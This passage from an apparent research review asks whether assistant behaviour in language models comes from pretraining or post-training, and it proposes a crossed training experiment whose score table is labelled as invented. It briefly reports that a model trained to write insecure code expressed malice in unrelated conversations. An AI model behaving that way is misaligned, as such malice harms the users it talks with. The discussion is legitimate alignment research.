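The average leads are small. The Qwen2.5 32B base model beat its assistant in all three groups, although the consensus came from tuned models, which should favour the assistants. Llama 3.1 8B's assistant, however, had a clear lead. The averages leave out the criteria on which base models failed most badly, which were about half of the criteria for Gemma 3 12B.

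Spangher and colleagues set several checks in advance for whether the base models worked properly in this set-up. Only the Qwen2.5 32B pair passed the three checks that apply to individual pairs, and its model family failed a fourth, so the researchers treat the numbers as descriptive. Adding the assistants' scores under the new prompt to the analysis changed the grouping of 430 criteria, compared with 319 when they added the base models' scores instead. So a change of prompt format can matter at least as much as the absence of post-training.

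Studies without such controls are hard to interpret. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) compared how the Qwen3 1.7B base model and its assistant answered introspective questions. The word "philosophy" appeared in 34% of the assistant's answers and less than 9% of the base model's. But the assistant received prompts in the chat template, while the base model received plain prompts because it produced gibberish with the template. The paper acknowledges that this mixes the effect of post-training with that of the template.

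Matching can also confirm a finding. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) first used each assistant's own template to measure internal activity linked to refusal. It then repeated the test using the same plain-text cue and text position for base models and assistants. The activity was still stronger after post-training in all six pairs, although the pattern across layers varied.

Giving both models the same prompt rules out a difference in wording as the cause of a gap, but that wording may still resemble one model's training data more than the other's. A fair comparison therefore needs to test both models on a shared prompt and also test each on the best prompt available for it.

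### The case for pretraining and the case for post-training

Marks and two colleagues at Anthropic make the most developed case that assistant behaviour comes from pretraining. In their view, a model learns during pretraining to simulate many characters, real and fictional, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They cite evidence that tuned models reuse internal representations from pretraining, including those for traits such as sycophancy. Training can also shift these traits in ways that fit a character. For example, a model trained to write insecure code may express malice in unrelated conversations, but does so much less if the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code.

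*The Assistant Axis* (2026) supports this view with a direct test on base models. It identifies a direction in the activations of tuned versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B that corresponds to acting as an assistant. With this direction added to their activations, the base models tended to complete phrases such as "My job is to" as helpful kinds of people would. The direction seems to have become associated with being an AI later, in post-training.

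The mathematics gap is only weak evidence against the claim that assistant behaviour comes from pretraining, because that claim is mainly about character. Marks and colleagues say that how far post-training only elicits existing capabilities is very poorly understood. They cite one study in which models struggled to learn unfamiliar ciphers, and another in which small models seemed to learn to solve difficult chess puzzles from scratch. They also expect the case for pure elicitation to weaken as post-training grows.

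One of their own experiments shows a behaviour that did change in post-training. They wrote part of a user's message in which a coin flip would decide between a harmless task and a harmful one, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 complete it. In its completions, the coin landed on the harmless task 88% of the time and on the harmful one 1% of the time. Over 50 variations, the base model typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability. The tuned model was writing the user's turn, so its bias extended beyond the assistant's own replies.

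The case that assistant behaviour comes from post-training is strongest for refusal. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) argues that post-training builds the refusal decision largely from scratch. It compares a direction linked to refusal in the base model with the one that controls refusal in the tuned model. Across 13 late checkpoints of base training, the cosine between them stayed between 0.139 and 0.155, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. Random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions usually have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, so the tuned model may have inherited something from the base model, but not much.

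This is nearly the opposite of the sycophancy result, where most of the important heads were already in place. The two studies use different measures, so the contrast is only suggestive. Still, different parts of an assistant's behaviour probably have different origins, in which case a single figure for "assistant behaviour" would not be very informative.

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) found that base models match human behaviour more closely than their post-trained versions in almost every comparison, and that the difference has grown over successive generations of Qwen models. This is good evidence that post-training changes behaviour broadly. But it is also consistent with the persona account, since a model that always plays one helpful character should be worse at imitating people in general.

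Others who credit post-training focus mainly on skill. Raghavendra and colleagues note that mathematics scores rise steadily with more examples, and Lambert cites large gains from changes made after most of pretraining. They could be right about mathematics even if Marks and colleagues are right about character.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

A crossed design would test skill and conduct together. Researchers would train four copies of one base model: one with style examples, one with mathematics and code, one with both, and one with neither. They would then give each copy separate scores for correctness and conduct. The scores below are invented to illustrate a possible result.

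| Added training data | Correctness | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral text only | 20 | 30 |
| Style examples | 35 | 70 |
| Mathematics and code | 50 | 40 |
| Both | 70 | 85 |

Here, style examples raise correctness by 15 points without teaching any mathematics or code, so that gain must be elicitation. Mathematics and code raise conduct by 10 points, perhaps because worked solutions teach a habit of checking. The style examples add 20 points of correctness when the model also gets mathematics and code, compared with 15 when it doesn't. This difference is the interaction:

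(70 − 50) − (35 − 20) = 5 points.

A large interaction would mean that the effect of each kind of data depends on the other, so dividing the credit between them would make little sense. Ablations that remove one kind of data at a time can't measure this interaction. Raghavendra and colleagues trained on chat examples and on mathematics examples, but not on both together.

The starting point should be a base model that has seen no instruction data, such as the Olmo 3 7B checkpoint from before mid-training that Vergara-Browne and colleagues used. The web text it was trained on probably includes some questions and answers, and a model saved partway through training may score low for unrelated reasons, but all four copies would share these drawbacks.

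To keep the two kinds of data separate, the style examples should also contain no calculations or programs, and the mathematics and code should read like a textbook rather than an assistant's replies. Each copy should train on the same number of tokens, with neutral text making up the difference. If a stronger model wrote the solutions, the experiment would also need a version that uses solutions written by the base model.

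*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) is a partial precedent. It trained the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B with matched settings, mostly on the same 16,000 harmless and 4,000 safety-related prompts. But it varied the training method rather than the data, and studied refusal rather than mathematics.

To measure correctness, researchers should give each copy several attempts per problem with the best prompt they can find for it, and use a grader that accepts any clear final answer. To measure conduct, they could use only problems that all four copies solve reliably, so that a lack of skill doesn't lower the conduct score. This would limit the test to fairly easy problems. They could then add a wrong answer from the user, remove a number the solution needs, or ask for the answer in an exact format.

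Conduct should also be measured in more than one way. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compared versions of a model that differed only in the last stretch of pretraining. How the versions ranked for sycophancy depended on whether the researchers scored raw probabilities, probabilities under a chat template or written replies. But the differences in how they later learned to refuse were stable across two detectors. The late pretraining data therefore changed the effect of post-training, which is a good reason to repeat the crossed design with more than one base model.

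The same tests should be run on the starting checkpoint, before any post-training, with a prompt like URIAL. If the prompt alone brought its conduct close to that of the copy trained on both kinds of data, there would be a strong case for attributing conduct to pretraining, even if a wide gap in correctness remained. If conduct scores stayed low under every prompt and rose only after training on style examples, much more of the conduct should be attributed to post-training, even on problems the base model could already solve.
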